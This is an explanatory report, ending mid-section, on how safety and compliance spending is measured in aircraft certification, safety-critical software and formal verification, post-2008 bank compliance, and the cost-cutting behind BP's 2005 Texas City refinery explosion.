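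The FAA has gradually returned Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. It had withdrawn that authority for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that its checks and Boeing's produced comparable findings about quality over eight months, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026.

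Alternating weeks allowed a fairly good comparison, because both sides checked aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and they may be less careful when it isn't. A final check is also a weak test of the whole process, since it can miss faults hidden behind finished panels, as the missing door-plug bolts were. The FAA says it will use the time saved to look for problems earlier in production.

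The FAA approved the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX, on 20 October 2026 (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). Boeing (2026) says certification took nearly 1,000 test flights and that the aircraft has an improved system for measuring the angle of attack. MCAS had acted on incorrect readings of this angle.

Boeing is also building more aircraft. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that the company is taking longer than planned to stabilize 737 MAX production at 47 a month because wing production has lagged. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November the FAA added a new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate. Boeing can't deliver aircraft from that line until the FAA finishes an audit. Meanwhile, the FAA's staffing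 model projects that the number of inspectors overseeing the manufacture of large transport aircraft will fall from 57 to 53 in fiscal 2026 and stay there in 2027.

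## Effort measurements in safety-critical software

A manufacturer can run a hundred copies of a pump until they break and estimate how often pumps of that design will fail. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, which can stay harmless for years until an unusual combination of inputs triggers one. Developers therefore rely heavily on checking how engineers specify, write and test the code. Most of the cost is people's time, so the share of a software project spent on safety is usually given as a share of effort, measured in hours or person-years.

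### How standards tie effort to hazard

Cars, railways and medical devices all have software standards that require more checking where a failure would do more harm. The standard for aircraft is DO-178C, which dates from 2011 and which American and European regulators accept as one way to show that software is fit to fly. The severity of the failure that the software could cause sets its level:

| Effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
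|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | E | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to demonstrate, for example that every requirement has a test. A check is independent if someone other than the author does it. Level A has two more objectives than level B and requires an independent check for 12 more. The number of objectives is a poor guide to cost, because one objective may take a single document and another thousands of tests.

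### The level A coverage test

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is an objective that applies only to level A. A decision is a true-or-false expression in the code, and conditions are its parts. To achieve MC/DC, engineers must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose that an aircraft's software allows reverse thrust only if *(A or B) and C* is true. A means that the left wheels are on the ground, B that the right wheels are, and C that the pilot has pulled the lever. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage*, a testing-tool company's explanation, uses the same expression. Two tests, one with everything true and one with everything false, would try each condition and each outcome both ways. But the software would pass both even if a programmer had typed *(A and B) and C* by mistake. MC/DC takes four tests:

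| Test | A | B | C | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so changing A alone can change the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. The mistyped version would fail test 1 because it would block reverse thrust with only the left wheels down.

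A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2^*n*. The difference is small for three conditions (four tests against eight), but *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports that some aircraft code has more than 36 conditions in one decision. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

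Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. The survey recorded opinions, not hours, and other evidence suggests that the extra testing is modest. Hayhurst and colleagues give counts for about 20,000 expressions in level A software from five aircraft components. About 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC needs the same two tests that level B already requires, and only 4% had four or more. The cost may come mainly from the rule that engineers must derive their tests from the requirements and not from the code. When the tests miss part of the code, engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is incomplete or the code shouldn't be there.

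### How much effort goes into checking

People often say that testing takes half or more of the cost of software. In 1979, Glenford Myers wrote in *The Art of Software Testing* that a typical project spent about half its time and over half its cost on testing, which he presented as common knowledge rather than his own finding. Four years earlier, Fred Brooks, who had run the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, advised managers in *The Mythical Man-Month* to set aside half the schedule for testing and a sixth for writing code. He said most projects he had studied spent half their schedule on testing, whatever they had planned. But testing's share of the schedule can differ from its share of the cost, because a few testers can hold up a release for months at little cost.

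Some project data supported the claim. In 1973 the software engineer Barry Boehm published breakdowns for several large American projects, including the SAGE air-defence system and the Gemini and Saturn V space programmes. Testing took roughly 45–50% of the effort. It took about the same share on OS/360, a commercial product whose failure would rarely have killed anyone. Most of the often-quoted half is therefore the effort needed to get complicated software to work at all, and counting it all as safety spending would give an ordinary software company a very high safety share.

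Cost models come closer to isolating the extra effort that safety requires. Boehm's 1981 COCOMO model, fitted to 63 projects, multiplies the estimated effort by 1.40 if a failure could endanger human life. The 2000 version, based on 161 projects, uses 1.26. The extra effort is therefore 21–29% of the total. The multipliers apply to software of a given reliability, whether or not a regulator has to approve it.

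The usual estimates for DO-178C come from Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, which puts the increase in initial software costs at 25–40%, and at 20–40% for the previous version, DO-178B. Hilderman calls the idea that DO-178C is expensive a "popular myth", but his company, AFuzion, sells training and advice on the standard, so he has a reason to present compliance as affordable for firms that get the right help.

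His figures are also somewhat inconsistent. He says level D software costs 15% more than ordinary commercial software of medium quality, and that level C takes 35% more effort than level D. Level C would then cost about 55% more than ordinary software (1.15 × 1.35 = 1.55), well above his overall range. He also says that levels A and B cost about the same, which fits the finding that most decisions in level A code have one condition.

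The vendor's overall range is close to COCOMO's, but this is weak confirmation because they measure different things. Independent studies are hard to do because, as John Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the companies don't publish their internal data. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, notes that outsiders learn about a company's process mostly from incident reports.

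The increase is also smaller than the full assurance count, because ordinary software already includes some testing. Suppose that an ordinary project takes 100 units of effort, 30–50 of them for testing, and that compliance adds 25–55 units, all of them for checking:

| What counts as assurance | Share of total effort |
|---|---|
| Only the effort that compliance adds | 20–35% |
| All testing and checking | 44–68% |

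"Half or more" is therefore plausible for aircraft software, provided that the count includes tests the developer would have run anyway.

NASA funds one small part of this work through its independent verification and validation programme, which sends engineers from outside a project to check the project's most critical software. In the early 2020s the programme received roughly $40 million a year, less than 0.2% of NASA's budget. But most of that budget pays for rockets, spacecraft and research, so this percentage is far lower than the programme's share of software spending. If software took a hypothetical 5% of NASA's spending, independent checking would come to about 3% of software costs. Project teams do most of their own testing, which the programme's budget doesn't include.

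### Whether the process makes software safer

Aircraft software has a very good safety record. When Rushby wrote, no one had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. But he argues that nobody knows how well DO-178 works, or why. The record might be due to the standard, or to experienced companies, close supervision by aircraft manufacturers and an industry that investigates every accident.

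He also points out a gap in the standard's logic. Regulators set a maximum failure rate for each kind of hazard, such as one in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure, while the objectives are all about whether the code is correct. It isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. Rushby connects the two with a formula, in which a dangerous fault is one that could ever cause a safety failure:

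*chance of failure ≤ chance that the software has a dangerous fault × chance that it fails if it has one*

Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system has a fault, so they set the probability of a fault to 1. They then typically require random testing to show that the software fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is called on. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If regulators accepted that careful development had cut the probability of a fault to one in ten, testing would only need to show a failure rate below one in 100, which takes about 300 tests without a failure.

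Aviation regulators make the opposite assumption, that faulty software will fail. The second term is then 1, and the case depends entirely on the development process. Rushby doubts that the process is good enough to be relied on alone. Judging by several incidents, he thinks recent aircraft software may fail once in 10 million hours or more often. He also thinks extensive testing of whole systems may bring the second term below one in 1,000, although developers take no credit for it under DO-178B. The process itself might then leave a one-in-10,000 chance of a fault. These are rough judgements, but if they are right, some of the safety that people credit to the software standard comes from tests that another department pays for.

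The incidents also suggest that much of the effort is misdirected. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178B was good at removing programming errors, at great cost, but testing code more thoroughly against a faulty requirement only confirms that the code implements it. The 737 MAX crashes a few years later fit the pattern, since the main fault lay in what Boeing designed MCAS to do.

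An alternative is to make developers write a safety case for their particular system. Rushby thinks this can give stronger assurance at lower cost, because engineers can skip work that doesn't matter for that system. A safety case also adapts to new technology faster than a standard does. Regulators accepted the standard DO-178B for about 20 years before its successor appeared. But the quality of a safety case depends on the people who write it, whereas a standard contains decades of shared experience and gives weak companies a minimum to meet.

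An assurance share includes money spent on poor safety work, such as the safety case for the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which BAE Systems prepared for the Ministry of Defence. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

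Rushby cites the review's verdict as a reason for caution about safety cases, but he doesn't conclude that standards are enough. He would keep the standard and write down the argument behind it, including the purpose of each objective. Regulators could then judge whether a new method serves the same purpose.

### The cost of proof

Tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step. These proofs used to take so much work that few projects tried them. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of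 proof.

The seL4 team estimated in 2009 that designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The proof took 20 person-years, or 90% of the total effort. About nine of those 20 went into research and general-purpose tools, and without them the proof's share is 83%. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six person-years, which would lower the share to roughly 73% with no loss of assurance.

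Artificial intelligence has since reduced the effort of formal verification much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the proofs at a billion lines. Nobody needs to read them, because a small, separate program checks every step.

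These proofs establish much less than seL4's. They cover 239 entry points, the places where an existing test feeds data into a library, and show that the program will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks on any input under 64 megabytes. A library that unpacked a file incorrectly without crashing could still pass. The proofs also assume a simplified model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. Dividing 20 person-years by a few weeks would therefore exaggerate how much the effort required for proof has fallen. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual work, but this is the company's own figure and applies to translating material from one proof language to another.

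Even a smaller improvement would transform the safety share. If the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4 became 100 times cheaper, they would shrink to about six weeks. The proof's share of the total would fall from 83% to 5%, and the kernel would be exactly as safe. In general:

*assurance share = (price of a check × number of checks) ÷ (cost of building + price of a check × number of checks)*

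Suppose a company spends $10 million on building a product and another $10 million on ten checks, so checking is 50% of its spending. The price of a check then falls from $1 million to $100,000. If the company buys 50 checks, it does five times as much checking, but the share falls to 33%. If it buys 200, the share rises to 67%. Cheaper checking lowers the share only if the number of checks grows by a smaller factor than the price falls. AI also makes code cheaper to write, which raises the share.

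Savings in regulated industries depend on whether a proof can replace existing work. A supplement to DO-178C gives developers credit for formal methods if the analysis can't miss an error of the kind it looks for. But tests can serve several purposes. Rushby notes that MC/DC also forces engineers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that can never run. A proof that covers only the correctness of the code wouldn't provide those benefits, so a level A developer may have to pay for the proof and keep many of the tests.

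Proof also does not fix faulty requirements. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs require less effort, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Rushby's evidence from aircraft incidents also supports their argument. Companies usually record the hours spent on specifications as design, so a count of assurance hours would leave out the work that now matters most.

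## Surveys and payroll data on bank compliance after 2008

Banks give much of their checking to separate departments, so the staff who do it are easier to count than in software projects, where the whole team shares the checking. These departments grew quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, when new laws and very large fines came within a few years of each other.

### What changed after the crisis

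Several large banks failed or needed a government rescue in 2008 because they had borrowed heavily to buy assets that lost value. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It required large banks to undergo regular stress tests, which estimate their losses in a severe recession, and to write resolution plans for closing down in an orderly way. International regulators agreed to raise the minimum for common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, from 2% to 7% of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

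Prosecutors meanwhile became stricter about money laundering. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion after admitting that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. By early 2014, JPMorgan Chase's settlements with the federal government over various matters had cost it about $20 billion, according to a news report quoted by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial rules.

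Compliance staff at a bank check that it obeys the law, for example by confirming who its customers are. Risk managers estimate how much the bank could lose and set limits on its lending and trading. A bank can follow every rule and still be close to collapse. Banks often report the two groups together, so the figures for large banks below mostly cover both.

Neither group's budget includes equity, a bank's closest equivalent to a nuclear plant's containment building. New rules in 2013 raised JPMorgan Chase's risk-weighted assets by about $150 billion. Holding 10% equity against that increase would take $15 billion. The bank can still invest this money, so the cost is only the extra return that shareholders expect over what lenders expect. If that extra return is a hypothetical five percentage points, the cost is $750 million a year, which a full count of safety spending would include.

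### Hiring at the largest banks

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders in April 2014 that by the end of that year the bank would have added 13,000 people to its regulatory, compliance and control work since the start of 2012. The Lincoln Daily News reports that he put the extra cost of complying with new rules at $2 billion a year. That is about $154,000 for each new employee, so hiring could explain most of the extra cost. IOL reports that 8,000 people, about 3% of the bank's staff, worked only on preventing money laundering.

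The 13,000 new employees equal 5% of the 251,196 people the bank employed at the end of 2013. That 5% covers only the increase in safety staff, because Dimon didn't say how many people already did this work. JPMorgan Chase's *Financial Highlights* show that total staff fell by about 7,600 in 2013, so control work grew while the rest of the bank shrank.

Citigroup expected to have nearly 30,000 people working on regulation and compliance by the end of 2014, a third more than at the end of 2011. Its total staff fell from about 266,000 to 241,000 over the same period, so the share of staff doing this work rose from roughly 8.5% to 12%. According to the US Justice Department, HSBC's American bank had 92 full-time employees working against money laundering in January 2010 and about 880 in May 2012.

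Some of this growth may be relabelling, since a bank can move an existing employee into a control department. Banks also had reason to publicise large numbers, because they wanted to show prosecutors that they had reformed and politicians that the rules were expensive. A commentary quoted by Better Markets calls the 2014 letter Dimon's "most sustained and quantified complaint about financial regulation yet". It mentions a million hours spent on resolution planning, which is equivalent to a year's work by about 500 people, or 0.2% of the bank's staff.

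### Surveys of community banks

Data on spending are better for small banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators, has surveyed community banks every year since 2014. In the 2025 survey, 268 banks in 32 states responded, all with assets below $10 billion (CSBS, 2025). The banks chose whether to take part, and CSBS did not test whether they were typical.

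The bankers estimated what share of each type of expense was due to compliance. The average was 13% for staff, 17% for data processing, 24% for legal services, 29% for consulting and 36% for accounting and auditing. Staff had the lowest percentage but made up nearly 60% of all compliance costs, because banks spend much more on staff than on the other items.

These figures allow a rough estimate of compliance as a share of noninterest expense, which is everything a bank spends except interest and loan losses. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City puts pay and benefits at 54% of community banks' noninterest expense. Compliance staff would then account for 13% of 54%, or about 7%. If staff make up about 60% of compliance costs, total compliance costs are about 12% of noninterest expense.

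Earlier estimates cover different banks and use different methods:

| Year | Compliance as a share of noninterest expense |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 13% |
| 2014 | 5.5% |
| 2015 | just over 8% |
| 2016 | 7.7% |
| 2025 | about 12% |

American Banker's *13% of Noninterest Expense Goes to Compliance, Fed Finds; Banks Renew* describes the source of the first figure, a Federal Reserve economist's review of 15 studies. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* summarises the source of the middle three, a St. Louis Fed report based on CSBS surveys. The table can't show whether Dodd-Frank raised costs at community banks, since the highest figure predates the law by almost two decades. Bankers also gave dollar amounts for 2014 but percentages in 2025, and a percentage is easier to guess.

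Only part of this spending is meant to keep the bank solvent. In 2025 the bankers attributed 27% of their compliance costs to "safety and soundness" rules, 25% to money-laundering rules and 23% to consumer protection. If compliance makes up 12% of noninterest expense, safety and soundness rules account for about 3 of those 12 percentage points. Preventing money laundering also protects the public, so whether to include that spending depends on whose safety the figure is meant to cover.

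The burden is heaviest on the smallest banks. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, compared the smallest and largest quarters of banks in ten years of CSBS surveys. In 2024 the smallest quarter had assets below $188 million and the largest had more than $922 million. The ranges below run from the lowest yearly average to the highest:

| Expense | Share due to compliance, smallest quarter | Share due to compliance, largest quarter |
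|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11–16% | 6–10% |
| Data processing | 17–22% | 10–14% |
| Legal | 17–31% | 14–21% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41–50% | 26–40% |
| Consulting | 49–64% | 19–30% |

The gap was statistically significant in every year for staff, data processing and consulting, but in only one year for legal costs. Only 9–12% of American banks answered each survey, so managers with complaints may be over-represented.

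The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) covers 469 banks that had reported their compliance costs for 2014. Banks with assets below $100 million spent an average of $163,800, or 8.7% of noninterest expense. Those with $1–10 billion spent $1.8 million, or 2.9%. The share is probably higher at small banks because $163,800 pays for just one or two employees, and a bank can't hire part of a compliance officer. The St. Louis Fed warns that the results would be biased if small banks exaggerated their burden.

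Even honest survey answers leave out some compliance work. Mark Packard of Central Bank in Utah told CSBS that his bank's compliance costs had risen by about 62% in five years. That figure excludes the time customer service staff spend checking identity forms, which he finds hard to track.

### Estimating compliance from payrolls

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimated compliance costs from the work employees do, using government data on about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

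They began with a government database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks, 19,636 in all. They searched the descriptions for words such as "regulation" and "statutes", then read the matches and removed mistakes, such as "codes" that meant computer code. This left 829 tasks. Each got a score of up to 1, with lower scores for tasks that had several purposes or a less certain link to regulation. The researchers then averaged the scores within each occupation, giving more weight to important tasks, and applied the results to each employer's payroll:

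*compliance share = sum of (wages paid to each occupation × that occupation's score) ÷ total wages*

Compliance officers have the highest score, 0.343. Suppose a firm pays $10 million in wages, including $200,000 to compliance officers and $800,000 to managers with a hypothetical score of 0.05. If nobody else does any regulatory work, compliance costs $68,600 for the officers plus $40,000 for the managers, or 1.1% of wages.

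The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under the strictest definition and 3.33% under the broadest, which includes tax compliance. The broad definition gives a national total of $239 billion in 2014, or $289 billion with equipment. The hours implied by the strict definition equal 49% of federal agencies' own estimates of the time businesses spend on compliance, and those implied by the broad definition equal 121%, so the true figure may well lie between the two.

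The strict definition probably understates banks' compliance share. A firm that employed only compliance officers would score just 34%, because the rest of their listed tasks don't mention regulation. If Citigroup's 12% of staff in regulation and compliance had the same score and earned average wages, they would add only about 4 percentage points to its compliance share.

The median firm's compliance share is below 1%, but a few firms spend more than 10%. Industry explains 36% of the variation between workplaces and the state they are in explains 0.1%, leaving 64% unexplained. An industry-wide safety share is therefore a poor guide to what any one company in it spends.

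Firm size explains some of the rest. Trebbi and Zhang report in the *Review of Financial Studies* version of *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that compliance takes the largest share of wages at firms with around 500 employees. Their share is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The smallest firms are exempt from many rules, while the largest can give the work to specialists who serve the whole company. Among community banks, however, the smallest bear the heaviest burden. One likely reason is that even a tiny bank holds insured deposits and so must follow the main banking rules.

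The economy-wide range of 1.3–3.3% is far below the 19–39% of R&D estimated earlier for drug safety, or the 8–15% of development cost for parts of the approval process for small aircraft. One reason is that the economy-wide average includes shops and restaurants, which face fewer safety rules than drug companies. Another is that the method counts a task only if its description refers to regulation, so it classifies running a drug trial or bending a wing until it breaks as research or testing, even when the law requires the work.

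The payroll method also leaves out spending on structures, such as reinforced concrete walls, and on work by outside firms. These omissions matter less in finance than in most industries. An industry survey that Trebbi and colleagues cite found that labour made up 94% of financial firms' compliance costs, compared with 68% in manufacturing. But community banks report that staff account for only about 60% of their compliance costs, so the method would miss much of what they spend on software, auditors and consultants.

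### Whether banks became safer

Common equity, which absorbs losses, rose at the largest American banks from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12% in 2016. But the economists Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers found in 2016 that market measures of risk, such as how much bank shares moved, had not fallen as this increase would imply. They suggested that banks' future profits had become less valuable, partly because of regulation, leaving banks with less of a cushion against losses. Any safety gained from the extra equity comes from shareholders' money, not from the thousands of new compliance staff.

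The St. Louis Fed's later report, based on nearly 1,100 community banks, found no apparent link between how much a bank spent on compliance and how well it performed with regulators. This doesn't prove that the money was wasted, because a bank in trouble with its regulator has to spend more to fix the problem, which could hide a benefit. The St. Louis Fed's 2016 study found that larger banks, which spent a smaller share on compliance, had management ratings at least as good as those of smaller banks.

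Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, followed within two months by Signature Bank and First Republic. It had invested large inflows of deposits from technology companies in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers could lose money if the bank failed.

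The bank had no chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023. The vacancy was a serious lapse, but it probably didn't cause the failure. The bank had already bought most of the bonds, and it had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk at times since 2017. In April 2022, instead of reducing the risk, it changed its model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. The Federal Reserve's review called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and also criticised supervisors for acting too slowly. The supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed.

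Counting staff at Silicon Valley Bank would not have revealed the danger, since the vacancy was one job out of about 8,500. The stress tests of the time might not have revealed it either. The bank had not yet taken one, partly because Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019. The main scenario in the 2022 tests also assumed that interest rates would fall, as they had in 2008.

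Large compliance departments haven't prevented repeated penalties either. Regulators fined Citigroup $400 million in 2020 for weak risk management and controls, and $136 million in 2024 for fixing them too slowly. JPMorgan paid $920 million in 2020 because its traders had manipulated metals and Treasury markets. In 2021 Britain's regulator fined HSBC £64 million over its monitoring of transactions between 2010 and 2018, when it did most of its compliance hiring. These cases don't show how many offences the new staff prevented, and a bank with more compliance staff may detect and report more of its own misconduct.

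A bank that spends too little on compliance can face criminal prosecution. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Its managers had enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets did not rise from year to year even as the bank and its risks grew. According to prosecutors, the bank left 92% of its transactions by volume unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

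### Deregulation and automation in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since begun to loosen the rules. American Banker's *Survey* reports that they cut a capital requirement for the largest banks in November 2025. They also proposed lowering an optional capital standard for community banks from 9% to 8% of assets, starting in October 2026 at the earliest. Lower capital requirements can make a bank less safe without changing the size of its compliance department, so a narrow count would not reflect the change.

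Bankers saw regulation easing at first, but by mid-2026 they were less sure. The share who rated regulation an extremely or very important risk fell by 13 percentage points in the 2025 survey, though it was still 75%. In a quarterly poll, CSBS (2026) found that its measure of optimism about regulation had fallen again, and concluded that conditions "might not be easing as much" as the previous poll had indicated.

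Automation could reduce compliance costs further. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), about 53% of respondents said they were testing AI or using it in a limited way, though not necessarily for compliance. Packard hopes AI will slow the growth of his bank's compliance costs. Monitoring for money laundering is an obvious place to start, because software can sort through the alerts that employees now review by hand. If software let JPMorgan do the same work with half of the 8,000 people it had working on money laundering in 2014, the share of its staff working on safety would fall by 1.6 percentage points. But because a bank can't count the laundering its software misses, a bad system that closes many alerts could look efficient for years.

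## Accident investigations of budget cuts at refineries and offshore wells

A refinery that neglects maintenance can also look efficient for years, because pipes corrode slowly and most leaks never catch fire. Oil companies seldom publish what each plant spends on maintenance, so outsiders tend to learn the figures only after a disaster.

The fullest record of safety spending at a refinery or offshore well concerns BP's plant in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), concludes that cost-cutting and a failure to invest had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe, a pattern similar to one investigators had found at NASA.

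### The cuts at Texas City

Much of the decline began under Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999. Maintenance spending fell 41% between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending fell 84% between 1992 and 2000.

After the merger, BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. At the refineries, the target applied to fixed costs such as pay, training and routine maintenance. The Texas City refinery cut these by 23% in one year, after inflation. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45%, which implies a drop from about $73 million in 1998 to $40 million in 1999. The refinery also saved money on inspection staff, fire drills and safety committee meetings. The leader of one BP refinery thought a 25% cut was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to apply it in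 full.

In 2002 a new site director found Texas City's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study counted more than 80 leaks of flammable hydrocarbons in 2000 and 2001, warned of a possible major accident and recommended $235 million of extra maintenance spending. A second internal study blamed the plant's condition on maintenance cuts over the past decade. Local managers responded with a five-year, $150 million proposal that mostly covered pipes, docks, storage tanks and utilities. The process units, where the 2005 explosion happened, got much less attention. In October 2002 BP's head of refining told managers that the business was in "crisis mode" and that they should curb spending.

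A 2003 audit criticized a "checkbook mentality" in which managers spent whatever money they had instead of working out what the risks required and asking for a budget to match. In late 2004 BP's refining executives nevertheless called for a new 25% budget cut for the following year. Texas City's manager objected and won back less than half of the cut. The refinery had just made a profit of over $1 billion, more than any other BP refinery, so BP could have afforded the repairs.

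The refinery's safety plan for 2005 was dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion. It listed as a key risk that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

### From the budget to the explosion

On the morning of the accident, operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours while the valve that should have drained it stayed closed. The level gauge showed the liquid below nine feet and falling when it was actually at 158 feet. A high-level alarm failed, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to see through.

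The liquid overflowed through relief valves into a drum with a stack that opened into the air. About 7,600 gallons shot out in under two minutes, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007). An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

Several conditions that day followed from earlier decisions about money:

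| Decision | Known saving | Condition on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two control-board jobs into one (1999) | Part of the 25% cut | One operator ran three units |
| Halve the training budget (1998–2004) | $1.4 million a year | Operators had no simulator practice and little training for emergencies |
| Build a smaller flare line that couldn't serve this unit (2002) | $150,000 | Liquid escaped into the open air |
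| Put off repairs to instruments | Unknown | Operators didn't know the tower was full |

BP had merged the control of two units into one job, then added a third unit to the control-board operator's work. By BP's own assessment, running all three in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. A start-up needs far more manual control than normal running, and reviews had repeatedly recommended a second operator for start-ups. The operator had also worked 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night.

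The training department that served Texas City and BP's other sites in the area shrank from 28 people to eight, and computer courses replaced much of its classroom teaching. Texas City received about 60% of the training money and staff. The unit's training coordinator spent only about 5% of his time on training because he was filling in for other people.

A flare burns escaping vapour safely, and its drum collects liquid. In the 1990s, Amoco dropped a $400 million project that would have replaced all the open stacks. In 2002, engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make the flare's pipe large enough to serve this unit too. A refinery manager told them to build only what BP had already approved and to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The smaller pipe saved $150,000, not counting what it would have cost to connect this unit. The investigators concluded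 that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

Some of the failures had causes other than the budget cuts. Technicians had calibrated the level gauge using an outdated data sheet, probably unchanged since 1975, long before the cuts. BP put the trailers near the unit mainly for convenience, and industry guidance on relief systems didn't cover an overfilled tower. Crews had also let the liquid rise too high in most earlier start-ups. The cuts did the most damage by removing people and equipment that might have caught such mistakes.

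### Good injury figures and failing equipment

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, while personal safety means preventing falls, vehicle accidents and similar injuries. BP mainly measured personal safety. In July 2004, Texas City's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to the head of refining. Yet leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

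Both trends could be true because a leak that doesn't ignite usually injures nobody. The refinery could have 208 more leaks a year without any more injuries, even though each leak was another chance of an explosion. Meanwhile, a campaign to make people wear harnesses could lower the overall injury rate by reducing injuries from falls.

Bonuses made the problem worse. Cost targets determined 50% of the site's bonus, while the injury rate, the only safety measure, determined 10%. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The process safety manager said the on-time rate had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Executives considered intervening at Texas City after three deaths there in 2004, but held back because injury rates had improved.

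BP had already been warned about this after three serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. Three of its safety engineers, including Texas City's process safety manager, wrote that safety had been "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions" and that injury figures were a poor guide to major hazards.

Maintenance spending was as misleading as the injury rate. Texas City's rose by 33% in 2003–2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries' performance, found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, so managers set a goal of closing the 25% gap. The same firm ranked Texas City 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available for use.

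Texas City's spending was high partly because of neglect. Like the firm in the quality-cost example that saves on prevention, the refinery was paying for failures that earlier maintenance might have prevented. Its spending looked too high against an industry benchmark, even though its equipment was among the least reliable in the country.

### The Baker panel and BP's reply

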